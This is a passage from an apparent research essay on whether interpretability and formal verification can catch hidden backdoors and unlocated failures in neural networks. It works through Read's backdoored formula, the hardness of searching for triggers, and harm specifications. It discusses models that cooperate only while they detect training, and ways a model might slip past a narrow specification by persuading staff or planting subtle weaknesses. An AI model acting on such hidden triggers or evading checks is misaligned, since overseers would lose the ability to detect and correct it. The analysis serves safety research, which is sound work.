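Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense because it uses how the function computes its answer. The obvious way to extend it is to look for parts of a network that are almost never active. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this approach. With 30 on-or-off inputs, the original formula is simply "x₂₉ and x₃₀". The version with the backdoor goes through the inputs in order and updates a running value s:

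s₁ = x₁

sₖ = (sₖ₋₁ or (x₃₀ and xₖ)) and xₖ, for k from 2 to 29

The second formula's answer is s₂₉. When x₃₀ is on, each step just copies xₖ, so the answer is x₂₉, as in the original. When x₃₀ is off, the running value stays on only if every input so far has been on. So if x₁ to x₂₉ are all on, the answer is "on" instead of the original's "off". The two formulas disagree only on this one input out of 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. Yet every gate in the second formula receives every combination of its own inputs at least an eighth of the time, so none of them looks dormant.

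Variance and output change give opposite results here. The running value is on for at least a quarter of all inputs, so it has plenty of variance. But if we set it to "off" between any two steps, the final answer changes only on the trigger. A description based on variance would probably keep the link that carries the backdoor, while one based on average output change would drop it. A measure closer to the output is therefore not always safer, and a rare failure can come from parts that are often active on other inputs.

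Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting such a formula before checking it. In a simpler equivalent form, one part tests whether x₁ to x₂₉ are all on, and that part is almost never active. For a neural network, the corresponding step would be finding better components, which SAEs and parameter decomposition are meant to do.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, somebody can hide a behavior in a program so well that no feasible analysis of the program would find it. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such deliberate concealment, and developers can examine the whole training process as well as the finished model.

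Christiano and colleagues study backdoors mainly as an analogy for a model that cooperates only while it detects signs of training. The analogy is imperfect because a backdoor's trigger is chosen at random, while the real trigger would come from the model's architecture and training data. They are therefore wary of defenses that relearn the function from samples, since a similar learning process produced the bad behavior. They have more hope for a defense that could identify the mechanism the model uses to detect training, but they have few examples of mechanistic defenses so far.

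### The cost of checking every input

A network's weights determine its output on every input, including the trigger, so someone who has the weights has all the information needed to find the trigger. The obstacle is the amount of computation the search could take. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. One can check a possible trigger quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

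The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the question is whether any choice of zeros and ones satisfies them all. For this condition, a small piece of the network computes

1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃))

which is 1 if the choice satisfies the condition and 0 otherwise. (Other pieces force each input to be close to 0 or 1.) The network adds up the results. With 100 conditions, its output gets close to 100 only on an input that satisfies every one of them. That input is a trigger in the full sense of the word, so anyone who could always find triggers quickly could also solve every such puzzle quickly.

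Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired some gaps in this proof and showed that the problem is still hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The problem is much easier when only a few neurons are nonlinear, because each ReLU is either on or off, and once we fix which are on, the network is linear and easy to check. A network with 20 ReLUs has about a million on-off patterns, while one with 300 has about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

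This is a good reason to simplify a network before verifying it, as the methods that merge neurons do. But a result about the smaller network applies to the original only if the difference between the two has a known bound.

These results concern the hardest cases, and there may be fast methods for the kinds of networks that people train. Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, built as prototypes for an aircraft collision avoidance system. In practice, their method could ignore many of the ReLUs. They proved, for example, that the system never reports that the way is clear when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. But even the smallest language model that Li and Subramani studied has over 700 times as many neurons as each of these networks, and proving a property of one network doesn't guarantee that the next will be as easy to verify.

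### Relevance without a trigger

Hard computation is a different problem from an undefined goal. Let H be a harm specification that gives 1 for a harmful output and 0 for any other, and let S(x) be the output of the simplified description. We can require that

maximum over inputs x of |H(M(x)) − H(S(x))| = 0

The description must produce a harmful output on exactly the inputs where the network does. The trigger is one of the possible inputs, so the requirement is well defined even if nobody knows the trigger or the component. This is the best argument that a criterion fixed in advance could preserve a failure nobody has located.

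In the three-coordinate example, suppose that an output above 5 is harmful. Without the trigger, the first two coordinates can add up to at most 0.4 + 4 = 4.4. With the trigger, the output is at least 10 − 4.4 = 5.6. The output is therefore harmful exactly when the trigger is present, and a description that contains only the third coordinate classifies every input correctly. The second coordinate largely determines the output on ordinary inputs, but it does not affect whether the output is harmful.

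Without a harm specification, we could only ask how much removing each coordinate might change the output. The largest changes are 0.4, 4 and 10. A cautious person might set the cutoff at 0.3, which keeps all three coordinates and simplifies nothing. A cutoff of 0.5 would drop the first, but someone who doesn't know what the harm looks like has no particular reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.3. In a large network, many components can probably change the output noticeably on some input, so a low worst-case cutoff might keep nearly everything. This happened on a small scale with the proved circuits for aircraft taxiing, which kept almost every component.

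Scoring components one at a time can fail even with a perfect harm specification. If a second copy of the third coordinate also added 10 on the trigger, removing either copy would leave the output above 5, so each would score zero. A description that dropped both would then omit the harmful behavior. The requirement above avoids this because it tests the whole description at once.

### Harm that the specification leaves out

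This depends on H being right. The aircraft networks are an unusually easy case, because each one takes five numbers (a distance, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible pieces of advice. One property that Katz and colleagues tested is that the network must not report that the way is clear when another aircraft is directly ahead, coming closer, and between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away. Even this precise property doesn't cover an aircraft 1,900 feet away, which needs a separate one.

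Harm is much harder to specify for a model that writes text or uses a computer. Suppose a specification counts only attempts to deliver harmful code to an outside party. A model that persuaded an employee to install the code, or left a subtle weakness in its own work, would not count as harmful. H would be 0 with or without the component responsible, so we could drop that component and still meet the requirement.

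The simplified description can also hide a danger that ordinary criteria would have kept visible. Suppose outputs below −4.2 are also dangerous, but nobody noticed. The original network can produce such an output, since its first two coordinates can together reach −4.4. The simplified description, which keeps only the third coordinate, never outputs anything below zero. Ranking the coordinates by variance or by output change on ordinary data would have kept the first two.

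A broader specification reduces this risk but keeps more of the network. At the extreme, if every change in the output counts as possible harm, we again keep all three coordinates. I expect useful specifications to lie in between, but there is no obvious way to tell from the network alone whether one is broad enough.

Using a language model to judge harm doesn't solve the problem either. A judge that is wrong on 1 percent of outputs might be accurate enough for estimating an average. But a maximum is taken over all inputs, including those whose outputs the judge gets wrong, so a search could turn up many of the judge's mistakes before it found any real harm.

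Harm can also build up over many steps that each look ordinary. Suppose a component shifts each of an agent's actions by 0.01, far below the cutoff of 0.3. If the shifts add up, they total 10 after 1,000 steps, as much as the harmful third coordinate contributes on its trigger. A specification that checks each action separately would miss this. AISI's five stages pose a similar difficulty, because looking into an outside party may be normal during security work, while the last stage is clearly an attack.

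One remedy is to apply H to the whole sequence of actions. The requirement is still well defined but can become far harder to check. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) studied ReLU networks only four neurons wide that receive their own output as their next input. They asked whether any starting point in one region could lead to another region, which we can think of as the harmful one. For a modest number of steps, the problem is NP-complete, like checking a single network. If the limit on steps can be exponentially large, so that a ten-digit number allows billions of steps, the problem provably has no polynomial-time solution. With no limit, it is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

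This is because such a network can imitate any computer program by storing the program's memory in the digits of its activations. Deciding whether it ever reaches the harmful region is therefore as hard as deciding whether a program ever stops, which no algorithm can do for all programs.

The undecidability result relies on numbers with unlimited precision. A real computer has a finite number of states, so the question can be answered in principle, though there could be too many states to check. However, the networks that Bournez and colleagues studied receive no input after they start. An agent receives emails, web pages and error messages, so a proof about its behavior over many steps would also need assumptions about how the world might respond.

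### What to rely on

Greenspan and colleagues hope the right notion of scale would separate coarse behavior from fine detail, so nobody would have to check inputs one by one. They think even a partly proven separation could limit how far dangerous behavior can go unnoticed in small-scale interactions.

This would remove the need to know the trigger, but somebody would still have to specify the harm by choosing the observable. The network also has to have such a separation, and Greenspan and colleagues accept that a failed scheme might reveal cases where worst-case guarantees cannot be achieved. Read's formula seems to be one of these cases. On all but one input, we can ignore the first 28 inputs, but on the remaining input all 28 matter.

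Some critics of detailed interpretability draw a more pessimistic lesson from ecology and neuroscience. They argue that a large model in a rich environment may be computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can predict its behavior faster than running it. Coarse models can still make robust predictions about such systems, but only about a few things. The ideal gas law predicts the pressure of a gas without following any molecule, and an ecologist may be able to predict the mix of species in a forest but not which tree will fill a particular gap. For AI, these critics favor simple safeguards, such as limiting the actions a system can take.

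That proposal helps with unlocated failures, because if a system has no way to send data out, we don't need to know which component might send it. But the limits also restrict what the system is useful for, and they have to hold in practice. The argument from irreducibility is a less convincing reason to give up on the model's internals. The proofs about aircraft networks show that we can prove a model never does one particular thing without predicting everything it does. Coarse predictions are also most reliable for averages over many events, and a one-in-a-billion failure barely changes such an average.

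Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that any current approach, whether or not it looks inside the model, will provide highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems (*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, 2025). He wants interpretability to be one layer of defense alongside others such as honeypots, which are situations designed to tempt a model into revealing its intentions. In a talk later that year, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said his team had moved away from trying to understand models completely and toward methods it can test on today's models.

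This seems a sensible way to divide effort, but several layers protect us only if they fail in different situations. Two checks that depend on the same threat inputs may miss the same behaviors. Nanda told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that he has come to favor probes because they are simple and work. But probes usually need labeled examples of what they are supposed to detect. For a failure nobody has located, it would make sense to pair them with a method that doesn't need labeled examples, such as limiting the model's actions or analyzing its weights.

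In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that years of mechanistic work have failed to give insight into how AI systems behave because the work rests on a flawed basic assumption. The alternative is to work from the top down, starting with behavior or with patterns across many neurons and going into finer detail only where necessary. The refusal direction is a good example, because researchers found it by comparing averages, without first explaining any single neuron.

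The same example shows the limit of a top-down approach. The researchers already knew that models refuse requests and had plenty of examples. If nobody has seen a harmful behavior, researchers don't have two sets of inputs to compare. Top-down methods therefore seem better for studying a known danger than for finding an unknown one, although changing the activations might produce the first examples.

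The hope for a complete list of a model's features, sometimes called enumerative safety, is at the other end of the range. If we could list everything a model can represent or do, we could look through the list for anything dangerous without knowing what would trigger it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has a related hope. He points out that jailbreaks can currently be found only by trial, and suggests that looking inside models might make it possible to block all of them systematically.

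Of all these views, this one would help most with a failure that nobody has located, but it is also the furthest from what current tools can do. SAEs leave out part of the activations, separate training runs often produce different features, and rarely active features are hard to label. Even a complete list of features might not be enough, because features that are harmless separately can be harmful together. An SAE with 32,768 features, like the two trained on Qwen 1.5, has about 537 million pairs and nearly 6 trillion sets of three. Similarly, each gate in Read's formula would look ordinary if inspected individually, because it takes 29 steps in a row to produce the one wrong answer.
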